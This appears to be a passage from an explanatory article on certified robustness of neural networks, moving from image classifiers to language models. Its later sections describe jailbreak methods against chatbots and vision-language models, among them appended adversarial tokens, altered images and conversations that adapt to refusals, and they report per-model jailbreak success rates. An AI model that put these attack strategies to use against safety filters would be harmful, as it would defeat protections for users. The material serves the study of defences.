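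Li and colleagues use PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which aims for an estimate that lies within a chosen error of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, 18,445 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs with any given property to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

The inputs come from a program that generates handwritten characters, so researchers can draw as many as they like from a known distribution. For each character, the algorithm ACE estimates how often a random perturbation within ε changes the answer and checks whether that rate is at most a limit t. In a test with 800 characters, 95.0% met the limit when t was 10⁻⁵, 86.4% when it was 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% when it was 10⁻¹⁵. With the imaginary network, all characters would meet the first limit and none would meet the other two.

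Ordinary sampling can't measure rates that small. ACE repeatedly keeps the tenth of the perturbed copies that are closest to a wrong answer and makes new copies from them, so it can estimate one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. This is slow, so in that test ACE did it for only 60 characters and fitted a line to predict the rates of the others from their margins. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the random choice of characters but not for errors in those predictions.

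Mu and Lim also average over the perturbations. Their "tower robustness" is the probability that a model answers correctly after a random input receives a random perturbation. If 95% of inputs have an error rate of at most 1% under perturbation, tower robustness is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The name comes from the tower law, the probability rule that allows averaging in two stages.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness, since a model is right on the whole neighbourhood of any input that it classifies correctly with a certificate. But high tower robustness doesn't imply high certified accuracy. The imaginary network, for example, has a tower robustness of 99.9999%. Mu and Lim report a lower bound on tower robustness above 90.6% for one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, where the best certified accuracy in the 2026 competition was 35.49%. Tower robustness is useful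 for a camera with random sensor noise, but it doesn't rule out attacks, because attackers don't choose perturbations at random.

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) let an attack choose the perturbation. They define risk as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly until a named attack, with a fixed norm and ε, changes the answer. The inputs and some parts of the attack, such as its starting points, are random. For the attack's settings, such as the number of steps, they assume the attacker will use the most damaging choice from a finite list.

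The procedure is a hypothesis test. It assumes that the risk exceeds 10% for at least one setting, and declares the model safe only if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under that assumption. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and allowed a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, so a model passes only if the attack at its worst setting succeeds on no more than about 80 pictures. They used an algorithm to search for that setting because trying every setting would take too long.

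The theorem covers only the settings of one attack, so a new attack could defeat a model that passed. The imaginary network would pass if the attack usually failed to find the adversarial examples, which occupy a millionth of each neighbourhood. Feng's description of the method in AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), as a test of whether a model can hold up under any kind of attack, is broader than the theorem.

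| Guarantee | Input | Perturbation | Result for the imaginary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | Random | Every one within ε | 0% |
| ACE, with t = 10⁻⁵ | Random | Random | 100% |
| Tower robustness | Random | Random | 99.9999% |
| PROSAC | Random | Chosen by one attack at its worst settings | Depends on the attack |

### Other networks from the same training recipe

A confidence interval for one network doesn't apply to another, even if a developer trains both the same way. Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers differed only in their random seeds, but the share of inputs certified at ε = 0.007 was 83 percentage points higher for the best than for the worst. Le and Cao tested all ten on the same 100 inputs, so luck in drawing the inputs can't explain a gap that large.

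To make a claim about the training recipe, a developer has to treat the seed as random too, so ten networks are a sample of only ten, however many inputs the developer tests on each. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval around the networks' average of 54.3% runs from about 34% to 75%.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. None reported confidence intervals, and each paper's largest claimed improvement was between 2 and 10 points. The standard deviation across seeds reached 11.8 points even for the networks that detect frost on Mars. Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements are unconvincing.

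The case for better reporting is strong, but Le and Cao's numbers may not carry over to the papers they surveyed. They used ordinary training, while many of those papers used methods designed to make networks easier to certify. They also chose perturbation sizes at which certification was starting to fail. For digits, the average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a small difference between networks could produce a large difference in the number of certificates.

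Le and Cao object to keeping the network with the most certificates, because this turns the random seed into a setting tuned on the test data. The certificates remain valid because they apply to that particular network, but the selection biases its certified accuracy upwards. Measuring the accuracy again on a fresh sample would correct this. On the Mars pictures, where results on one half of the inputs often predicted results on the other half poorly, much of the selected network's advantage might disappear.

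### An attacker who chooses the starting input

All these results assume that the original input is drawn at random and that the attacker can only alter it. An attacker who can choose the starting input can pick an unusual one. Li and colleagues similarly object that local verification covers only inputs within a fixed distance of a given input, while an adversary can go beyond that distance.

A low failure rate on random inputs doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can submit any input. The attacker starts with two images that the model classifies differently, queries the model on the blend halfway between them, and repeats this on a half of the line whose ends still get different answers. After seven queries, the ends differ by at most 1/128 in any pixel value, slightly less than 2/255, so the attacker has an input that isn't locally robust at ε = 2/255.

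Such a blend may be useless to the attacker, who usually wants the model to misclassify a meaningful picture. A filter for banned images is a more realistic case. The attacker may have thousands of banned pictures and need only one to get through. If 1% of them are vulnerable, a random set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one that is. The attacker can try each picture and upload whichever succeeds, so the filter can be beaten even though 99% of the pictures resist attack.

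In other settings, attackers can't choose the input. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs whatever the factory produces, and a hospital scanner records whichever patient comes next. If an attacker can only interfere with the signal, and must decide to do so before seeing the picture, its chance of success on any one picture is at most the share of pictures that aren't robust. Certified accuracy on a random sample gives an upper limit on that share, provided the sample came from the same camera or scanner under the same conditions.

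An attacker who sees each picture before deciding whether to alter it can wait for a vulnerable one. If the failure mass is 0.01% and the system receives 10,000 pictures a day, about one vulnerable picture arrives each day. The operator should therefore multiply the failure mass by the number of inputs the attacker can watch to estimate how many of them will be vulnerable.

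## What can an operator conclude from a certificate on a live input?

An operator who expects one vulnerable picture a day can run a verifier on every picture as it arrives and act on the model's answer only if the verifier certifies the picture. If an attacker has changed the answer by altering a picture by at most ε, the original picture lies within ε of the altered one and gets a different answer. The altered picture is therefore not locally robust at ε, and a sound verifier will not certify it.

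The best argument for certificates on single inputs is that the proof holds wherever the input came from, even if an attacker chose the starting picture or the data have shifted since the developer tested the model. An estimate from a random sample can fail in either case.

### Certifying each input on arrival

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call certifying live inputs "inference-time certification". It uses the same pairing of classifier and verifier that can turn any classifier into an abstaining model.

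For example, the toy classifier with its boundary at 0.6946 puts a live input of 0.85 in class 1. With ε = 0.1, a verifier can certify this answer because the boundary is about 0.155 away. If someone has altered the input by up to 0.1, the original was between 0.75 and 0.95, and that whole range is in class 1. The verifier can't certify the answer for an input of 0.75, because the original could have been 0.65, which is in class 0.

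The time needed to certify an input depends on the verifier. The next table uses Murray's times for a Lipschitz check on a laptop, the smoothing time from the 2021 comparison with a GloRo Net, and the five minutes that Mangal and colleagues cite for verifying a small network that wasn't trained for certification. The networks and machines differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Method | Time per input | Computing time for a million inputs |
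|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz check | 2 to 16 milliseconds | 0.6 to 4.4 hours |
| Randomized smoothing | About 4 seconds | About 6 weeks |
| Bound propagation with branching | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 9.5 years |

Mangal and colleagues conclude that only Lipschitz checks are fast enough for live use, and that developers should therefore train networks to be certifiable from the start. This is a little too strict for smoothing because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, an operator can spread the noisy copies over any number of processors. That shortens the wait, though the total computing stays the same. Smoothing's small chance of error also adds up in live use. At 0.1% per input, a million inputs a day could produce up to 1,000 false certificates a day on average.

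### When there is no certificate

Mangal and colleagues suggest that the operator reject an uncertified input or pass it to a person. The operator could also run a slower, tighter verifier on the input first. Each option needs enough capacity to handle the uncertified inputs. If the verifier fails to certify 20% of a million daily inputs, that means 200,000 cases a day.

A missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, though Cullen and colleagues argue that it is the only reliable and actionable information that certification currently provides. On one of Murray's CIFAR-10 networks, a Lipschitz check certified 46.1% of unaltered test pictures and left 53.9% without a certificate. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the test pictures were not robust. The remaining 20.5% may or may not be robust, so up to 38% of the uncertified pictures could have been robust ones that the check was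 too conservative to certify.

As with abstaining networks, an attacker can also make the model withhold an answer. If an original input has a certified radius r, the transfer rule guarantees only a radius of r − ε after an alteration of size ε. The live input needs a radius of at least ε to get an answer, so an answer under attack is guaranteed only if the original had a radius of at least 2ε. With a Lipschitz check, the share of pictures certain to get a correct answer under attack is therefore the certified accuracy at 2ε, not at ε.

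### Certified wrong answers

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, and a live input has no label to check it against. Cullen and colleagues conclude that an operator can't use a certificate to distinguish a clean input from one that an attacker has already altered. Their extreme case is a version of the constant classifier mentioned earlier, which gives the same class with probability 0.75 under noise, whatever the picture shows. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input, even pure static, a certified radius of 0.34.

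The argument is compatible with Mangal and colleagues' theorem that a certified live input is not an adversarial example, because the two papers use the term differently. Mangal and colleagues require an adversarial example to lie within ε of the original and to be classified differently from it. Cullen and colleagues also consider alterations larger than the certified radius. The table shows what the operator can infer in each case, taking the original's true class as the right answer.

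| What happened to the input | Model's answer for the original | Certified answer for the live input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| Nothing | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altered by at most ε | Right | Right |
| Altered by at most ε | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altered by more than ε | Right or wrong | No guarantee |

If an attacker altered the original input by at most ε to produce the certified one, the model would have given the same answer to the original. An attack can therefore change the answer and still produce a certified input only if the alteration exceeds the certified radius. In the toy case, an attacker who moves 0.65 to 0.85 changes the answer from class 0 to class 1, and the certificate at 0.85 for ε = 0.1 is still valid.

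An operator can't tell from a live input alone how far someone has moved it. The operator needs some other reason to believe there is a limit on that change, such as the physical range of a sensor's noise. Attackers can also cause misleading certificates, and Cullen and colleagues advise showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

A certificate can still be evidence that an answer is right, if a labelled test shows that certified answers are right more often. Murray's results allow this comparison for ordinary, unaltered inputs:

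| Network | Accuracy on all inputs | Inputs certified | Accuracy on certified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 78.0% |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 71.9% | 82.9% | 75.6% |

On CIFAR-10, certified answers are right much more often than answers in general, but 22% of them are wrong. An operator who treated every certified answer as correct would accept a wrong answer for about one in ten of all pictures, certified or not. These rates come from the labelled test and could change with the data, but the certificates would remain valid.

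### Changes outside the certified norm

A certificate in one norm usually gives a much weaker guarantee in another. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion. For an input with d values, a certificate of radius r in the ℓp norm covers every ℓq change of up to

- r, if q is smaller than p;
- r·d^(1/q − 1/p), if q is larger than p.

Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius this way multiplies it by 1/√d, the factor used earlier for smoothing. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 0.009 per value, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can make a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the certified radius.

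Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a small radius. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into a single value. Changing one value by 9/255 takes the input outside the certified box. The certificate doesn't prove that the model withstands such a change, though it may well do so.

Many changes that people would hardly notice are far larger than either radius. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture is black and the right half is white, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1 each. That change has an ℓ2 length of 9.8, almost 20 times the radius of 0.5. Brightening every value by 0.1 gives a length of 5.5. Rotating the camera or adding fog can change the picture even more. An operator can conclude almost nothing about such changes from a pixel certificate of this size.

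### When the running network differs from the proof

The guarantee can also fail for changes smaller than ε if the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the deployed network rounds its results. Lipschitz checks overestimate how fast scores change, which leaves some room for rounding error. Murray tested whether that room is enough, using a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations without rounding.

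In principle, a certificate can be false when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray found certified inputs whose answers changed within the certified radius for three ordinary image networks running in float32, a common 32-bit number format. Those radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search over 8-bit images found no false certificate for any certified test image.

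A malicious developer can make the problem much larger. Murray built versions of the same networks in which rounding errors were about a million times larger. The MNIST version was 98.33% accurate, against 98.40% for the original, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, a search found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. For the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the search found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of its certificates. The search could have missed others for both networks. An operator who buys a network from someone else can't detect this by testing accuracy or by checking the exact-arithmetic proof.

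Murray's repair adds a limit on the rounding error anywhere within ε of the input to the Lipschitz check, so the margin must exceed K·ε plus that limit. The repaired check rejected every known false certificate, but it also certifies fewer inputs, as the table shows for float32. The last column uses measurements from a more precise run of the network to tighten the limit.

| Network | ε (ℓ2) | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
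|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with ε, and larger inputs allow larger rounding errors. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture. Murray designed the measurements for tests before deployment, so an operator certifying live inputs should plan for the lower figures.

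An operator can also run the network in float64, which uses twice as many bits per number as float32. In float64, the repaired check certified exactly as many inputs as the check that ignored rounding, but in float16 it certified none. The number format can therefore determine whether live certification is useful at all, and operators often choose a smaller format to make a network cheaper to run.

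Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not formally verified.

### The "security theatre" criticism

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified guarantees may currently provide more "security theatre" than security. They expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to assume that the model is safe and neglect monitoring and other defences. They accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but argue that a false sense of safety could outweigh the gain.

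They offer no measurements of how operators react to certificates, so this remains a prediction. They compare certificates to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for personal data that critics feared would be adopted just for show, and call for similar research on users' expectations. Their practical advice is sound even if the prediction is wrong. An operator should treat the certificate as one part of a wider risk assessment, along with other screening and human review.

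Mangal and colleagues defended this kind of certification in 2023, while admitting that its practical impact was unclear. They accept that the ℓp threat model is unrealistic, since real attackers don't have to stay within ε and many can't set every pixel freely. They defend it as a minimum requirement because, they argue, a model that changes its answer after an invisible change to the pixels is unfit for security-critical use, whatever else it withstands.

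They also doubt that anyone could certify robustness to every change that preserves a picture's meaning, because nobody can define that set formally. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Researchers can certify a model against narrower sets of changes, such as rotations, by describing each rotation by its angle and using methods developed for pixel changes to cover every angle up to a limit. This takes a separate proof, which an ordinary ℓp certificate doesn't supply.

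The minimum-requirement argument is a good reason to want certificates but not to rely on them alone, and the two papers are compatible on this point. The false sense of security arises when a developer advertises "certified robustness" without stating the norm, the ε and the share of inputs that get a certificate.

Mangal and colleagues also show that a model's certified accuracy over a distribution is a lower bound on its accuracy against any present or future attacker who may alter each input by up to ε. The theorem assumes that inputs of different true classes are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted change alters an input's true class. The traffic signs mentioned earlier break the first assumption for any ε above 0.035 in ℓ∞. Because the bound describes an average, an operator can't use it to identify which live inputs will resist attack, so Mangal and colleagues treat testing before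 deployment and certification in use as separate tasks with separate guarantees.

### Requirements in standards and aviation guidance

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives a method for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It states that local guarantees apply to the test sample in question and "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". It uses "global" for properties that hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to specify for aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and an engineer can list the valid values, than for images, where individual pixels have no such meaning.

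The standard requires developers to define the network's domain, the set of inputs it is meant to handle, by clearly stated attributes. In its example of a face-capture system, the attributes include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and how much of the face must be visible. To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, a developer must also state a stability property, which describes how far the output stays the same as inputs vary over a specified domain. The developer can either check whether the property holds for a fixed limit or search for the largest stable region, much like the choice between a fixed ε and a certified radius.

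A companion draft from ISO/IEC (2025) presents statistical methods as a way to explore a wider range of conditions than local proofs can. It requires developers to cover the domain of use as far as possible with representative data, to test each part of that domain against a stated threshold, and to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. After deployment, they must regularly collect data that represent actual use and repeat the assessment, more often when the risk is higher. The draft also recommends checking whether a change of arithmetic or software has reduced robustness, the problem Murray measured.

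In its guidance, the *Concept Paper*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify a trained model's stability across its whole operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. The tests should include normal cases, edge cases and unusual combinations of conditions. A separate objective covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial cases. The agency calls formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they currently appear "limited to local evaluations".

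EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model could perform in operation than in development. It acknowledges that theoretical limits for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime. Applicants must check how any conversion or optimisation of the trained model, including the choice of arithmetic, affects its behaviour.

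Certificates on live inputs can't replace this evidence, because they are available only once the system is in service. A landing aid that correctly gives no answer in fog still meets its guarantee, but the pilot still needs to land. So the applicant has to know beforehand how often the system will answer in each condition, and what the crew will use when it doesn't.

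## Do the same limits apply to language models?

A language model's prompts and responses both differ from the inputs and outputs that the certificates so far assume. A prompt is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can't change by a fraction of a brightness step. The distance between two prompts is usually the number of tokens or characters that someone must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Responses are open-ended, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 different responses of 32 tokens. Models also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get different responses.

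A limit on the number of edits is also harder to justify than a limit on pixel changes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that someone trying to get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse doesn't need to hide the change. Known attacks add nonsense text that can be longer than the request.

### Judges as classifiers

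If every distinct response counted as its own class, almost any edit would change the class. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains this difficulty for attacks on training data. Changing one token shifts the probabilities of all later tokens, and under a certificate for the exact wording, every other wording is a failure, even a harmless one.

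Researchers therefore add a judge, which sorts responses into a few classes, usually "harmful" and "harmless". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of judge: a blacklist of words, a trained classifier and human moderators. The judge creates a decision boundary between inputs whose responses it classifies as harmless and those whose responses it classifies as harmful. The certificate then describes the model and the judge together, so it doesn't cover any kind of harm that the judge misses.

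### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoided open-ended responses by judging the prompt instead. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a text harmful or harmless. Against text added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any version.

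Suppose the filter flags a request, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method flags the altered prompt too. The proof holds for any filter and any choice of added tokens.

Other edits need more deletions. The table gives the number of checks for a 36-token prompt, with a 16-token request (about the average in their data) and 20 added tokens. Here n is the prompt length.

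| Where the added tokens may go | Growth in checks | Checks for n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n·d | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | About 55 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues went no further than six deletions, which took 28 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor.

Llama 2, a general language model used as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 AdvBench requests in its test set. These rates are also the certified accuracies for every d, because the guarantee covers whatever the filter flags before an attack. A larger d takes more time and creates more chances of a false alarm. With d = 20 and text added at the end, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

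The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so an attacker could still get a harmless one flagged. Kumar and colleagues consider such an attack pointless because users gain nothing from having their own requests refused. That reasoning is fair for a chat user, but less so when the prompt includes a document that somebody else wrote.

Erase-and-check needs only one flagged version, so it can cover more added tokens than a majority vote. If a majority of the versions had to be flagged, as in smoothing, d = 20 could cover at most 10 added tokens. Even so, erase-and-check only guarantees that a flagged request stays flagged with up to d added tokens, and it may pass with one more.

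### Smoothing for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image along with text. Attackers can alter the image so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Randomized smoothing can be applied to images because it needs continuous distances, which images have. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the text fixed, add random noise to the image many times and collect a response each time. A second language model labels each response, and the smoothing formula converts the share of the majority label into an ℓ2 radius.

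If the majority label is "harmless", no change to the image within that radius can make "harmful" the majority. An operator who sends out a single response gets a weaker guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of responses to noisy copies of the image harmless, the certified radius is 1.16, but a change of 0.5 could raise the share of harmful responses from 1% to 9%.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) as the judge. The average radius was similar to that of image classifiers. But for one of the four prompts they plotted, the model's responses were mostly harmful and certification failed. Certification still worked with 100 noisy images instead of 10,000, although the average radius fell by about half and certified accuracy by about 15%. Using 100 images took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000.

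Their analysis of the judge's mistakes assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless responses at the same rate w. If p is the true share of harmless responses, the share that it labels harmless is

q = p·(1 − w) + (1 − p)·w, so p = (q − w)/(1 − 2w).

With q = 0.9 and w = 0.05, p is about 0.94. Mistakes of this kind make the majority look smaller than it is, so a certificate based on q is valid for any w below one half, even when w is unknown.

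This argument depends on the judge having equal rates of misses and false alarms. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless response but misses 20% of harmful ones. If 55% of the noisy responses are harmful, it labels 56% of them harmless (the 45% that are harmless plus the 11% it misses). The method then certifies "harmless" for a model whose responses are mostly harmful, although the judge is wrong on only 11% of them. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately.

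Seferis and colleagues certify only changes to the image, because text has no direct equivalent of normally distributed noise. Smoothing methods for text exist, but they need a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, so the chance that at least one of the 50 is false could be about 40%.

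### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Other researchers estimate how often a model fails on prompts from a stated source. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, sample whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related but milder questions and defined several rules for drawing a random sequence of them. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and rule, and GPT-4o judged whether any response gave away the harmful information. From these judgments, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a new conversation drawn by the same rule would elicit that information.

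The table shows the median interval over the cybercrime goals for two of the rules. The first draws questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. The second moves towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Adapted to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
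| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The figures depend on the rule as well as the model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower limit is seven times as high under the second rule as under the first, and a real attacker may not follow either rule. The sample is also too small to certify a low risk. Fifty conversations without a failure give an upper limit of 7.1%, and an upper limit below 0.1% would require about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

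*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing such distributions, so that other people can inspect and change them. The paper reports that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave wrong or unsafe driving advice with a probability of at least 90% when shown images of right turns in the rain. With adversarial prompts, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses, at 95% confidence.

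The email result comes from a verifier called BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). It calculates the exact probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token, so it doesn't need to sample responses. It explores the most likely responses first. In one toy example, a model suggests commands for listing files, and the judge rejects commands that delete them. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER had found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected ones with a total of 0.09. The other 0.33 was unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable response was between 0.58 and 0.91.

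Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of sum to compute a lower bound on the chance of harm, which can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Ordinary sampling often finds no harmful response from a well-trained model, so the lower bound it gives is zero. A search steered towards harmful responses can find some and add up their probabilities.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on 300 random prompts per task, each combining a request with adversarial instructions. They call a prompt risky if the chance of a forbidden response is provably above 10%. The bounds for each prompt involve no sampling error, and the share of risky prompts has 95% confidence:

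- For leaked email addresses, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of the five models.
- For insecure code, at least 27% were risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama 3.3 70B.
- For toxic text, the lower limit ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for three other models.

BEAVER can also certify prompts as safe. In the toxic-text task, it certified 142 of the 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B, but at most one for each of the three worst models. A prompt certified as safe can still have a 10% chance of producing a forbidden response, so a user who sent it ten times could expect one. These verdicts also depend on the automatic classifier used to judge toxicity.

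All these results are averages over prompts. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) look for a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who chooses each message after reading the last response. If a model stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in every turn, whatever came before, its probability of staying safe is at least about 0.60 over ten turns and about 0.08 over 50.

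Liu and colleagues try to improve on this bound with a property called persistence. In each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation must stay safe and also keep most of its distance from unsafe states. This gives a lower bound of β^k on the probability of staying safe for k turns. But meeting both conditions can't be more likely than just staying safe, so β can't exceed the true worst-case probability of staying safe in a turn. The new bound is therefore better only if the old one used too low an estimate of that probability. Liu and colleagues also estimate β from samples, although the property has to hold for every safe state.

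### Neighbouring prompts that deserve different answers

The step-by-step boundary proof for stored images also works for text, so a system that refuses some prompts and answers others must refuse at least one prompt that is one edit away from a prompt it answers. A good image classifier can confine such pairs to blends that no camera would record, but in text some of them are ordinary sentences. "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I build a bomb shelter?" differ by one word, and a good system should refuse the first and answer the second. If the system had to treat every meaningful prompt the same as all prompts within one edit of it, it would get one of these two wrong.

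Erase-and-check makes this mistake by design. It deletes "shelter", and if the filter works, the filter flags the remaining text, so erase-and-check flags the harmless question. The harmless test prompts were about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie, so the high pass rates are weak evidence about questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Kumar and colleagues also trained the DistilBERT filter to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts. Training it this way on the shelter question would teach it to accept the bomb question.

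In medicine, one detail can change the right treatment, so two nearly identical cases can have different correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to change the correct answer to clinical cases by editing them as little as possible. The models succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts, and in 57% of the failures the correct answer stayed the same. This success rate measures how well the models write such pairs of cases and doesn't show how common the pairs are.

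A model's answer may change after an edit because the meaning changed or because the model is sensitive to wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) separates these causes by comparing the edit's effect with that of paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. On one set of altered medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

Counting edits is also a poor measure of meaning because a reworded request can be dozens of edits from the original and still mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that models often answered a question in the middle of a conversation after refusing it when it was asked on its own. Liu and colleagues' formal guarantee covers five character edits, so it doesn't extend to rewording.

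If "neighbours" meant only prompts that should get the same answer, the boundary proof would no longer apply, because no chain of neighbours would lead from a harmful request to a harmless one. A system could then be robust everywhere without making mistakes. But a judge would have to decide which prompts those are, and it could be wrong about prompts just as it can be about responses.

### Certified models and models in use

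BEAVER's bounds reach models with 70 billion parameters, but only for responses of up to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. Erase-and-check was tested with up to 30 deleted tokens when the added text was in one block. In late 2026, people use the leading models as agents that read long documents and work for hours, so prompts and responses can run to many thousands of tokens, and an attacker may control whole pages of the input. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that BEAVER's search grows rapidly with the length of the response. The search also needs the model's token probabilities, so the company that runs a model could use it, but outsiders who have access only through the company's interface can't.

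Sampling conversations has no such limit on model size, since it needs only the responses. But the newest models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2025, and the resulting intervals don't apply to the models that have since replaced them.
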